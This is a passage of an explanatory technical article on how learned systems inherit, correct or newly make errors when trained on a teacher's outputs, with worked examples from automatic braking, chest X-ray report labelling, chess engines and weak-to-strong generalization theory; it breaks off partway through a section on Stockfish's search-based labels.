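# How learned systems inherit errors from the systems that trained them

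## What it means to inherit an error

In machine learning, an inherited error is a mistake that a new system picks up from an older system that helped train it. Engineers who build a learned system, usually a neural network, need many examples of inputs paired with outputs. The quickest source of outputs is often a system that already does the job, such as a set of hand-written rules, a simulator, a planning program, a larger network, or an earlier version of the same network. The older system is called the teacher and the new one the student. (Researchers in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying recorded behaviour, call them the expert and the learner.) The teacher's outputs contain its mistakes. The student reproduces some of these, but not all, and also makes mistakes that the teacher never made.

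### Why new systems train on old ones

One reason is that a label, the answer attached to a training example, is expensive when a person writes it and nearly free when a program does. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) describes a network that imitates an existing controller for a nuclear power plant. The controller works out each action by solving an optimisation problem, and the researchers could run it in simulation as often as they liked. They used DAgger, a method in which the teacher labels situations that the student's own actions lead to, to add 100 more simulated 48-hour runs for each network they compared, and human operators could hardly have labelled at that rate.

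Another reason to imitate an existing system is safety at the start. A system that learns purely by trial and error does badly at first, and Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* that this may last for millions of steps. That is tolerable in a simulator but not in a data centre or a car. Records of a previous controller usually exist, however, and a new system can imitate those first. Hester's team tested this on 42 Atari games, using recorded human play in place of a previous controller's records. On 41 of the games, their program scored better over the first million steps than a similar learner without recordings, which needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a home heating agent began by cloning the house's historical controller, a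 start that its developers call "safe but suboptimal". The agent therefore inherited the old controller's faults along with its safety.

Continuity also matters, because people and other software adapt to how a system behaves, including its quirks. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photo manager whose new version makes fewer mistakes overall but mislabels old photos that the previous version got right. To the user this is a step backwards, and it can break any program that depends on the labels. Keeping the student close to the teacher reduces such surprises, but ordinary distillation, which trains a student to match the output of a trained network, also pulls the student towards the teacher's wrong answers. The paper's method therefore gives extra weight to the images that the old network classified correctly. On ImageNet, a standard test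 of photo classification, this reduced the share of images that the old network got right and the new one got wrong from 6.44 to 2.35 percent, while the overall error rate barely changed (30.29 against 30.47 percent).

That remedy depends on knowing when the teacher is right, which requires ground truth (the correct answer or the real outcome) obtained independently of the teacher.

### A braking controller with a blind spot

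A hypothetical car has a rule-based braking controller. Radar reports the distance and speed of objects ahead, and the controller brakes when the gap to one of them closes too fast. To avoid false alarms, another rule discards every object that has not moved since the radar first picked it up. The car drives for a year, logging the camera readings, radar readings and the controller's brake command at each moment. Engineers then train a network to produce the logged command from the logged readings. The controller is the teacher and the network is the student.

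The rule about stationary objects has a reasonable basis. In *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, Grove, Atwood and colleagues (2016) followed 150 trucks for a year and checked a sample of the warnings from their safety systems. Of the alerts about stationary objects, 98 percent were false for one manufacturer and 97 percent for the other, often because the radar had picked up something overhead or in a curve. A controller that braked at each of these alerts would nearly always brake unnecessarily. Carmakers have accepted the opposite failure, in which the car does not brake for a real obstacle, and have told drivers about it. Mopar's *Stationary Objects And Vehicles*, a page of owner's instructions, warns that the car's adaptive cruise control "does not react to stationary objects or vehicles".

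Road tests of five cars by IIHS (2018), the American insurers' highway safety institute, show the trade-off between missing stopped vehicles and braking needlessly. Every model except the Tesla Model 3 sometimes failed to respond to a stopped vehicle, but engineers criticised the Model 3 for needless braking, with 12 unexpected slowdowns in 180 miles, seven of them at tree shadows. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), a report by the US transport accident investigators, describes a Tesla Model S that was following another vehicle at about 21 mph with its Autopilot engaged. The vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a parked fire truck. With no vehicle left to follow, the Tesla accelerated towards its set speed and hit the truck at about 31 mph. The system had detected the truck half a second before the crash. (The investigators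 also blamed the driver's inattention.) The hypothetical controller is cruder than that system, but it would fail in the same situation.

In the logs, every stopped truck in the lane is labeled "do not brake". This error is systematic, meaning that it recurs whenever certain features of the input are present, so a student can learn it as though it were part of the task. A random error does not depend on the input in any way the student can learn. Suppose delays in the car's computer occasionally make the controller brake late, and nothing in the logged readings indicates when. The network cannot reproduce those delays case by case. But if they occur when the processor overheats, and the network receives the processor's temperature as an input, it can learn to brake late when the processor is hot. The same fault can therefore be random for one student and systematic for another, depending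 on their inputs.

Stopped vehicles are also a blind spot of the controller. A blind spot is a recognisable class of inputs on which a system errs consistently without signalling uncertainty. The controller's output in front of a parked truck is the same as its output on an empty road. The class has to be recognisable because any system performs badly on a set made up of its own mistakes. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) therefore requires a set of images that share a human-understandable concept and on which the model does much worse than on other images. The lack of any signal of uncertainty makes blind spots hard to find, because engineers looking for errors usually start with the cases where a model's confidence is low.

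A system can acquire a blind spot without any teacher. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) imagine a classifier whose training pictures show only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Colour separates the two, so the classifier may rely on colour alone. It will then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. If an older classifier had made the same mistake, an observer might easily conclude that the new one had inherited it.

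### Counting inherited, corrected and new errors

Suppose the engineers test the controller and the network on 1,000 recorded scenes, and know from independent evidence whether the car should have braked in each one. The controller is wrong on 100 scenes. The network repeats 70 of those errors, gets the other 30 scenes right, and makes 20 new errors on scenes that the controller handled correctly.

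| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller right | 880 | 20 (new errors) | 900 |
| Controller wrong | 30 (corrected errors) | 70 (repeated errors) | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

It would be a mistake to say that the network inherited 70 errors. Some scenes are difficult for any system, because of fog, say, or an oddly shaped trailer, and the network might have failed on them whoever had supplied its labels. To find out, the engineers need a control model: the same network design with the same training recipe, but without the teacher. Here it would learn from the true answers instead of the controller's commands. Suppose the control model is also wrong on 90 scenes, and that 40 of these are among the controller's 100. Only the excess then counts as inherited:

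inherited errors = repeated by the student − repeated by the control model = 70 − 40 = 30

This subtraction gives a count of errors, but it cannot show whether the network's failure in a particular scene came from the controller, because the control model's 40 errors need not all be among the student's 70. The count also depends on chance in training. Yan and colleagues report that two copies of one network, identical except for their random starting weights, both reached 78.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet but differed on 10.4 percent of the images. A careful count therefore averages over several control models.

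Subtracting the agreement expected by chance removes too little to isolate inherited errors, so the control model is still needed. Formal measures such as the "error consistency" of *Beyond accuracy* (2020) make this correction, and it is necessary because accurate observers often agree by chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two independent observers who are each right 95 percent of the time agree on 90.5 percent of cases. In the braking example, 100 errors and 90 errors scattered independently over 1,000 scenes would coincide on about nine, but the control model's errors coincide with the controller's on 40, even though the control model never saw the controller's output.

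Such coincidences can be large in language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. None of the three is known to have taught another, and overlapping training data is one likely cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection. The agreement could be a coincidence of this sort, or the models could have a connection that nobody has disclosed. Using an existing model as a control is therefore risky, because it may have learned from the teacher's output. If it has, the subtraction removes real inheritance along with the coincidences, and the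 count comes out too low.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) tests yes-or-no classifiers on jets, the sprays of particles that detectors at the Large Hadron Collider record. The classifiers have to pick out jets that come from top quarks. One of the teachers, a network called ParT, wrongly accepted about 510 of some 200,000 background jets in the test set. A student a tenth of its size, trained on both the true labels and the teacher's outputs, repeated 372 of those errors, corrected about 140 and made 87 new ones. The same student trained without the teacher made 329 of the same errors, so by the definition above, the student trained with the teacher inherited 43.

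The raw overlap of 372 errors thus overstates the inheritance more than eightfold. Correcting for chance would hardly have reduced it, since independent errors at these rates would coincide on only one or two jets. The estimate of 43 inherited errors may be somewhat low, because the distilled student made fewer errors in total than its control and so had fewer to share. But in all 30 teacher-student pairs that Agarwal and colleagues tested, the student repeated more of its teacher's errors than the control model did. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had done so.

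All 30 students were nevertheless more accurate than their controls. ParT's student made 43 more errors than its control on the jets that ParT got wrong, and 98 fewer on the jets that ParT got right. The same training produced both the inherited errors and the improvement, but the overall score shows only the improvement.

The average hides even more in the braking example, where the controller's commands gave the network 30 of the controller's errors and spared it 30 others. These effects cancel out, so the network and the control model are both right on 91 percent of scenes, compared with 90 percent for the controller. In scenes that the controller handled properly, the control model makes 50 errors and the network makes 20. The average also doesn't show which scenes the errors are in. If 25 of the 1,000 scenes contain a stopped vehicle in the lane, the network can miss all 25 and still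 score 91 percent.

The evaluation is even more misleading if the engineers have no ground truth and score the network against the controller's own commands, which is tempting because the commands are already in the log. A perfect copy of the controller, including its blind spot, would score 100 percent. The network disagrees with the controller on 50 scenes, so it scores 95 percent. Its 70 repeated errors count as correct answers, and 30 of the 50 disagreements counted as mistakes are scenes where the network was right and the controller was wrong.

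Ground truth for stopped vehicles is available, at some expense. NVIDIA's *Perceiving with Confidence* describes a radar network trained on labels from lidar, which uses lasers to record the shapes of surrounding objects. NVIDIA says the network can distinguish types of obstacle even when they are stationary. If so, radar does not force a network to ignore stopped trucks, and a network that ignores them after being trained by the braking controller probably learned to do so from the controller.

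### Five routes from teacher to student

The brake commands in the log are only the most obvious way for the controller's errors to reach the network. A teacher can shape a student by five routes:

1. Its labels: the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers, so the command "do not brake" in front of a parked truck becomes the target.
2. The situations it recorded: the teacher's own behaviour decides what enters the log, and a controller that always keeps a long gap leaves no examples of how to recover from a short one.
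3. Information it had and the student lacks: the controller may have acted on a signal that the network never receives, and the network must then tie each braking to whatever readings happened to accompany it.
4. Filters and rewards built from it: engineers may use the controller to select training drives or to score the network's driving, and a score that penalises every braking the controller would not have ordered also penalises braking for the parked truck.
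5. Shared starting weights: if the teacher is itself a network, the student may start from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and traits can then pass between them through data that appear unrelated to those traits.

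## Which label errors a student learns and which it averages out

A student does not learn every error in its training labels. Suppose engineers have 10,000 photographs of roads and want to train a network to report whether something blocks the lane. They prepare two sets of labels, each wrong on 3,000 photographs. In the first set, a faulty script flipped labels at random. The second set comes from a detector with a bug that inverts its answer whenever the headlights are on, so it mislabels all 3,000 night scenes and none of the 7,000 day scenes.

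Take the night scenes in which the lane really is blocked, and say there are 1,000 of them. In the first set, about 700 have the label "blocked" (1) and 300 the label "clear" (0). Nothing in the pictures separates the 300 from the 700, so the network has to give them all roughly the same output p. Training with squared loss looks for the p that minimises

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²

and the minimum is at p = 0.7. (Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has its minimum at the same place.) Since 0.7 is above one half, the network reports "blocked", which is correct. The same happens for every other kind of scene. In the second set, all 1,000 labels say "clear", so the best output is p = 0 and the network is wrong with complete confidence.

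Both networks are trained on labels that are wrong for 30 percent of the scenes. The first still gets every scene right, while the second reproduces every error.

The overall error rate of the labels therefore matters less than the share of wrong labels within each group of inputs that the student treats alike. A student that reports the more likely answer corrects the whole group if fewer than half of its labels are wrong, but if more than half are wrong, it gets the whole group wrong and can end up worse than its teacher. If night scenes make up 40 percent of the data and the detector is wrong on three quarters of them but right on all other scenes, 30 percent of the labels are wrong, but the student will be wrong on 40 percent of scenes.

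This arithmetic assumes plenty of data and a network that does not memorise individual photographs along with their flipped labels. It also assumes that labels are wrong at random, which is rarely true when the teacher is a program. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a rule or trained model gives each input a fixed label, with no outside process adding noise.

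### Chess players who blunder differently

Many teachers can supply the variation in errors that a single program lacks. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on records of human chess games from Lichess. The networks learned only to predict the next character of the record, without seeing the board or the rules. Each network trained on games between players rated below a ceiling of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers then rated the networks by having each play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. The networks with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, better than anyone in their training data. The network with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass its players.

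The improvement depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a network favours the move to which it assigns the highest probability. At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move as often as it predicts people would. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a student cannot beat its best teacher, because its expected score is the average of the teachers' scores. At a temperature of 0.001, the network nearly always plays the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

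Imagine a position in which 40 percent of players find the best move and the other 60 percent divide evenly among six different blunders. At a temperature of 1 the network blunders 60 percent of the time, and near zero it never does. But if the whole 60 percent fall into the same trap, the network near zero falls into it every time. A vote removes the blunders that differ from player to player and makes the shared ones permanent. (The same principle underlies taking a language model's most frequent answer to a question.)

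In the experiment, most of the benefit came from a minority of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000-rated network's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by 2.15 percentage points on average and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 percent.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed to improve on its players because their errors were less random: a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with random slips added, but the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied less in the data with the higher rating ceiling. This pattern comes from only three data sets, but it fits the theory, which requires wrong answers to scatter. Under that theory, a student can outperform a single teacher that slips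 at random, or several teachers who each know one kind of position and guess elsewhere.

### An exact formula for inherited error

When the answers are numbers, such as how hard to brake, an exact formula gives how much of the teacher's error the student inherits. Let f be the true answer for each input and let the teacher's output be g = f + e, where e is its error. The teacher's risk, written ‖e‖², is the average squared error over all inputs. The student computes a weighted sum of fixed features, such as speed and distance, so it can represent only some functions.

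With unlimited teacher outputs and squared loss, training finds the representable function closest to g. This is the projection of g, written Pg. What the projection leaves out is Qg, where Q = I − P and I leaves a function unchanged. The two parts of any function are perpendicular, so their squared sizes add up as in Pythagoras' theorem. The student's error is then

Pg − f = Pf + Pe − f = Pe − Qf

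and, because Pe and Qf are perpendicular,

student's risk = ‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives the result in this form. The first term is the part of the truth that the student's features cannot express, and a control model trained on the true answers would have exactly this risk. The second term is the excess over the control, which is the inherited error. The rest of the teacher's error, Qe, disappears. If the teacher brakes too softly in proportion to speed, a student with speed among its features inherits the whole fault. If the teacher brakes too softly for red cars, and colour is unrelated to anything the student receives, the student learns the average and brakes slightly too softly for all cars.

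Li and Cai compare two worlds in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, and differ only in how it divides.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error the student can represent, ‖Pe‖² | 1 | 4 |
| Teacher's error it cannot represent, ‖Qe‖² | 4 | 1 |
| Teacher's risk | 5 | 5 |
| Truth it cannot represent, ‖Qf‖² | 2 | 2 |
| Student's risk | 3 | 6 |

The student improves on its teacher by 2 in the first world and is worse by 1 in the second. In general, it improves on its teacher when it loses more error than truth, which means ‖Qe‖² is larger than ‖Qf‖².

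A student may therefore learn better from a teacher with large errors that it cannot represent than from a more accurate teacher whose small errors it can represent. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had structure. Li and Cai leave open how often this happens with real teachers.

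### Misfit as a measure of improvement

Engineers without ground truth cannot calculate Pe or Qe. They can measure the misfit, which is how far the trained student remains from the teacher's labels: ‖g − Pg‖², or ‖Qg‖². Suppose that the student is able to represent the truth exactly, so that Qf = 0. Then Qg = Qe, and the misfit equals the part of the teacher's error that the student has lost. Subtracting it from the teacher's risk leaves ‖Pe‖², so

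student's risk = teacher's risk − misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for a wider class of students. The functions that the student can represent need only form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them also belongs to the set. Let s be the function the student learns, and let ⟨a, b⟩ stand for the average of a times b over all inputs. Expanding the square gives

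‖g − f‖² = ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f‖² + 2⟨g − s, s − f⟩

Because the set is convex and contains both s and f, a small step from s towards f stays in the set. If the last term were negative, that step would lead to a function closer to g. But s is the closest function to g in the set, so the last term is zero or positive. The student's risk is therefore lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

Charikar's team tested this on synthetic tasks and on three collections of molecules, where the models had to predict properties such as solubility. The improvement matched the misfit almost exactly in the synthetic tasks and closely for the molecules.

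A large misfit is a good sign only if the student has better features than the teacher. When the researchers swapped the two models, so that the one with better features did the teaching, the misfit measured how much worse the student was than its teacher. The teacher's labels were then nearly correct, so departing from them was a mistake. A larger network can also have worse features than a smaller one. With little data for learning features, an eight-layer network learned worse features than a two-layer network, and it lost accuracy when it trained on the smaller network's output.

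*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality from the squared loss to a family of losses that covers classification with cross-entropy.

### When copying an error is costly

For classification, another argument starts from the inputs that resemble a mislabelled one. Lang and colleagues use film reviews as their example. The teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", an equally large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word. It then repeats all the rule's errors and cannot classify the reviews the rule left unlabelled.

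A student can be more accurate than the rule that labels its training data if its features reflect the meaning of the text. For example, the rule might label a negative review positive when it calls a film "an incredible waste of time", but correctly label a paraphrase that calls it "a horrible waste of time". If the student gives both versions the same answer, it cannot copy the first label without getting the second one wrong, which raises its training loss. When the correctly labelled paraphrases outweigh the mislabelled ones, the student minimizes its training loss by predicting the correct label for all of them.

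Lang and colleagues call this pseudo-label correction (a pseudo-label is a model's output used as if it were ground truth), and they prove it under two conditions. The first is expansion, which requires correctly and wrongly labelled inputs to have enough neighbours in each other's group. Neighbours here can be paraphrases, or any inputs that lie close together in the student's features. The second is robustness, meaning that the student gives most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours. For inputs of one true class, let α be the teacher's error rate, d the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher's labels, and c the strength of the expansion. For a fully robust student that fits the labels well enough, the bound is

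student's error rate ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2)

Without expansion, c is zero and the bound is just the obvious d + α. If expansion is strong and d is small, the bound falls below α, so the student must be more accurate than its teacher.

Extending the labels to inputs that the teacher skipped, which Lang and colleagues call coverage expansion, requires the skipped inputs to have enough correctly labelled neighbours. A tighter bound also requires enough wrongly labelled ones, so that the neighbours reflect the teacher's usual error rate. In the ideal case of full expansion and full robustness, it becomes

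error rate on skipped inputs ≤ (d − α)/(1 − 2α)

In that case, a student that disagrees with the labels exactly as often as the teacher is wrong makes no errors on the skipped inputs.

The researchers tried this on reviews from the film site IMDb, with a linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence network. On the negative reviews that the rule had labelled, the rule was wrong 11 percent of the time and the student 4 percent in the worst of five training runs. On the positive ones, the rule was wrong 33 percent of the time and the student 35 percent in its worst run. Expansion was much weaker for the positive reviews (0.50 against 0.85 for the negative ones), and the theory had not guaranteed improvement there. On reviews containing neither word, or both equally often, the student's worst error rates were 16 percent for negative and 29 percent for positive reviews, clearly better than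 guessing. The test is small and the method for measuring expansion is approximate, but the theory correctly distinguished the class where the student corrected the rule's errors from the one where it didn't.

The same reasoning applies to the braking controller that ignores stopped vehicles. The nearest neighbours of a stopped truck are other stopped trucks, and the controller labels all of them "do not brake". A network that relied only on these examples would copy the error. It might correct some of the errors if its features placed a stopped truck next to one moving at walking pace, for which the controller does brake. But speed is one of the network's inputs, so it can easily separate the two, and doing so helps it fit the labels.

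### Stopping early, regularisation and size

A flexible network can eventually fit nearly any set of labels, including wrong ones, so the length of training matters. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses artificial images that contain an easy clue, a hard clue or both. The teacher is a linear network, which cannot use the hard clues and does no better than chance on images that contain only those. When an image contains both, the teacher labels it correctly using the easy clue, and the student can learn the hard clue from the same image.

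Oh and colleagues prove that, with abundant data, the student's error on new images comes close to zero early in training, while the student still disagrees with a noticeable share of the teacher's labels. In their experiments, training the student until it fitted every label raised its error back to about the teacher's level. When data are scarcer, the student can fit every label and still do well on new images, as long as the data set is not too small.

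Stopping early works partly because networks learn some patterns faster than others. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in linear regression trained one example at a time. This training quickly fits the directions in which the inputs vary most and barely fits those in which they vary least. The student therefore picks up little of the noise that the teacher's own training left in the weak directions. This helps even when the student and teacher have the same architecture.

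Regularisation, a penalty that keeps the student's weights small, can have a similar effect, but the simple projection formula no longer holds. Li and Cai give the example of a learner that halves every answer. If the true answer is 1, the learner gets 0.5 from correct labels and 1 from a teacher that wrongly answers 2. The second result is correct because the teacher's error cancels the learner's bias.

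Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) show in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can outperform its teacher without any of these advantages. In their main case, both are linear models of the same class, trained to full convergence without regularisation. The student can still do better if the number of examples the teacher labels for it falls in an intermediate range. With fewer examples than weights, the student cannot reproduce the teacher completely. If it has too few examples, it also misses much of the true relationship, and if it has too many, it copies the teacher's noise. The limits of the range depend on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary, and in some cases there are two separate ranges.

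More labels from the same teacher can thus make a student worse. When Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more features than the teacher, extra labels eventually did harm if examples were scarcer than features. If features were scarcer, the student had to be wide enough to gain, and extra labels then helped.

Extra features also have two opposing effects in the projection formula. They shrink ‖Qf‖², because the student can represent more of the truth, but they enlarge ‖Pe‖². A student that could represent every function would reproduce its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes when a larger student is nevertheless better. It proves a misfit inequality that does not need a convex set or a student capable of representing the truth. The inequality holds on average over training runs and contains an extra error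 term, which vanishes when the student matches the average of all the teachers that could have produced it. Such a student keeps what those teachers have in common, including any shared errors, and loses what varies by chance. In an example with regularised linear regression, a large enough student matches this average.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Engineers who have to choose a stopping point or a network size need to know whether the student has in fact improved on its teacher. Measuring how the two behave on more unlabelled inputs does not settle it, and Li and Cai show this with a small example. Three independent coin tosses, u, z and v, each come out as +1 or −1. The teacher outputs 2u + z + v. The student has access to u and z only, so it learns 2u + z. Now consider two possible truths:

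| | Truth: ½u + v | Truth: −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's risk | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's risk | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student's improvement | −1 | 3 |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |

The inputs, the teacher's outputs and the student's outputs are identical in both columns, so someone without ground truth cannot tell whether the student has become worse or better. Any decision procedure will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. The misfit is 1 in both, and it fails as a guide here because the truth depends on v, which the student cannot represent.

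For a student s and a teacher g, the improvement is

‖g‖² − ‖s‖² − 2⟨f, g − s⟩

The first two terms can be calculated from unlabelled data. The last term depends on the truth f only at inputs where the teacher and student differ, so a modest number of true labels can show whether the student improves on the teacher. For a single student and teacher, the number of labels needed does not depend on how many features the student has. It grows with the noise in the labels and with the inverse square of the size of the improvement, so detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many labels.

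Li and Cai's exact formulas assume squared loss and a linear learner with fixed features, whose settings do not change with the labels. Training only the last layer of an otherwise frozen network fits these assumptions, but ordinary training of a deep network does not, because it changes the features. All of their experiments also use synthetic data. Their negative result carries over more easily than the formulas, because a general method for detecting improvement from unlabelled data alone would also have to work for linear students, and no method can do that without further assumptions.

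## Networks trained on the output of rules and simulators

Radiology, chess and weather forecasting have all moved from hand-written programs towards networks trained on those programs' output. In radiology, the first labels came only from the rules. In chess, the labels also reflected a search through future moves, and in weather forecasting they also reflected decades of observations. This extra information largely determined which errors disappeared.

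### Copying the rules that read X-ray reports

A network that finds disease in chest X-rays needs hundreds of thousands of labelled images, far more than radiologists have time to label. But radiologists have already written a report on each image, and a program can extract labels from the text. CheXpert, a rule-based program that does this, covers 14 categories, such as pneumonia, fracture and support devices (e.g. catheters and pacemakers). For each category, it searches the report for words on a hand-made list, then applies grammatical rules to decide whether the report describes the finding as present, absent or uncertain. If the report doesn't mention the finding, the label stays blank. Researchers used CheXpert to label two of the largest public collections, with 224,316 and 377,110 images, so image networks trained on these labels were also trained on its mistakes.

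In *Chexpert++*, McDermott, Hsu and colleagues (2020) trained a network to imitate CheXpert, because CheXpert's rules run slowly and give no probabilities. They started with a version of the language model BERT already trained on clinical notes, and trained it on 602,855 sentences with CheXpert's labels as the only targets. The network gave the same label as CheXpert on 99.81 percent of 29,166 sentences that were not in the training data.

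A clinician on the team then examined about 500 of the disagreements without knowing which system had produced which label. The clinician preferred the student's label in 60 percent of cases and CheXpert's in 27 percent, and found both wrong in 12 percent. Applied to 10,000 labels on new sentences, these shares give the following counts:

| Outcome | Labels out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Student and CheXpert agree | 9,981 |
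| Student right, CheXpert wrong (corrected errors) | about 11 |
| CheXpert right, student wrong (new errors) | about 5 |
| Both wrong, in different ways | about 2 |

The student's advantage is about 6 labels in 10,000, which is small compared with CheXpert's error rate. McDermott's team had two clinicians label 540 sentences, chosen so that each of CheXpert's possible answers appeared equally often. CheXpert agreed with one clinician on 69.8 percent of them and with the other on 71.6 percent. The student agreed with the second clinician on 72.0 percent. Its error was therefore 0.4 percentage points lower than CheXpert's 28.4 percent, a reduction of about 1.4 percent, or roughly two of the 540 sentences.

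The 540 sentences exaggerate CheXpert's everyday error rate because they contain few of the easy blanks that make up most labels in practice. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, also trained a BERT network on CheXpert's labels alone, but tested it on 687 ordinary reports that radiologists had labelled. It got 8 more of the 9,618 labels right than CheXpert did. A later version, also trained on radiologists' labels, got 131 more right than CheXpert, so CheXpert must have made at least 131 errors. The network trained only on CheXpert's labels therefore removed at most 6 percent of CheXpert's errors, net of the new ones it made. Its gain of 8 labels in 9,618 is close to the 6 in 10,000 calculated above.

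The corrections that did occur involve wording that the rules did not cover. CheXpert missed "cariomegaly", a misspelling of the term for an enlarged heart, but the student recognised it. CheXpert also labelled "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" as a fracture, because the phrase matched none of its patterns for negation, and the student labelled it correctly. BERT's earlier training on ordinary text probably explains these corrections. The network represents a misspelling or paraphrase much like the standard wording, for which CheXpert's label is usually right, and Lang and colleagues' theory predicts that a student will correct its teacher in this situation. The same tolerance for varied wording also produced new errors. CheXpert correctly labelled "acute and/or chronic pulmonary edema" as a definite finding, but the student labelled it as uncertain, apparently because of "and/or".

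The student did learn other mistakes from the rules. Both systems left the heart category blank for a "mildly enlarged heart", and both took the "removal" of a catheter as evidence that the patient still had one. These errors are systematic, so the student could learn them from the labels. The version that also learned from radiologists got these cases right, which suggests that the labels caused the errors, not the difficulty of the sentences. However, Smit and colleagues did not report how a network trained without rule labels handled the same sentences.

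An evaluation against the teacher would have hidden all this. Smit's team measured performance by F1, which combines the share of a system's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and equals 1 for a perfect system. The student scored 0.977 against CheXpert's labels on held-out reports, but 0.755 against radiologists' labels on reports from another hospital, hardly more than CheXpert's own 0.743.

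### What clinicians' labels added

McDermott's team next used the student's probabilities to decide which sentences a clinician should label. For each category, they picked the 100 sentences on which the student was least certain. Removing repeats left 1,086 sentences, which the clinician labeled in just over three hours. One more pass of training, which took less than 30 seconds, raised the student's accuracy from 72.0 to 79.1 percent and removed a quarter of its remaining errors.

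Part of that gain may reflect one person's judgement, because the same clinician labelled the extra training sentences and the test sentences. The improvement was much smaller when measured against the other clinician's labels. The two clinicians agreed on only 78.2 percent of the test sentences, so a score of 79.1 percent is about as high as the agreement between experts.

The team chose sentences for the clinician to review based on how uncertain the student was. Because the student was trained on CheXpert's labels, it is uncertain when it cannot predict CheXpert's answer, which is different from being uncertain about what the report means. The mistakes CheXpert makes consistently are easy to predict, so few of them would reach the clinician. Choosing some sentences at random would make these mistakes more likely to be found.

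Smit and colleagues had a larger set of expert labels: 1,000 reports on which two radiologists had agreed, three quarters of them for training and the rest for deciding when to stop. They compared several combinations of teachers, with these results on the 687 test reports:

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| CheXpert's rules | 0.743 |
| Network trained on rule labels only | 0.755 |
| Network trained on expert labels only | 0.705 |
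| Network trained on rule labels, then expert labels | 0.775 |
| Expert labels only, with biomedical pretraining and paraphrases | 0.770 |
| Rule labels, then expert labels, with both additions (CheXbert) | 0.798 |
| A second radiologist | 0.805 |

(The paraphrases came from translating the expert-labelled reports into German and back, which doubled their number.)

The gain from 0.743 to 0.798 is statistically clear, with a 95 percent interval of 0.039 to 0.070 for the difference, and the largest improvement was for pneumonia. The gain from the rule labels alone could be due to chance. The rule labels still helped, because CheXbert scored 0.028 higher than the same kind of network trained only on the experts' reports. The network learned most of the task, along with CheXpert's errors, from the 190,460 reports that CheXpert had labelled, and a few hundred expert labels were enough to correct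 a good share of those errors.

### Chess labels made by searching ahead

A chess engine combines a search, which plays out possible moves and replies, with an evaluation, which scores the positions where the search stops. A score of +1 means an advantage worth about one pawn. Until August 2020, Stockfish, the leading engine, used an evaluation that experts had written by hand from concepts such as piece activity. Its developers then added a small network as an alternative. According to the Stockfish announcement, they trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth".

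The network is an NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), a type Yu Nasu invented for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, explains that updates are efficient because a move changes only a few of the network's tens of thousands of inputs, so the engine can update the first layer's sum by adding and subtracting the weights for just those inputs. The network still takes about twice as long as the hand-written rules to score a position (*Chess AI*, 2021), so its scores have to be better to make up for the lost time.

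It could do so because its labels were better than the rules that helped to produce them. Let V₀(p) be the hand-written score of position p for the player whose turn it is. A search of depth d gives the position the score

V_d(p) = the largest value of −V_{d−1}(p′) over all positions p′ that one legal move can reach

The minus sign is there because a good position for the opponent is a bad one for the player. Only the positions at the end of the search get their scores from the rules.

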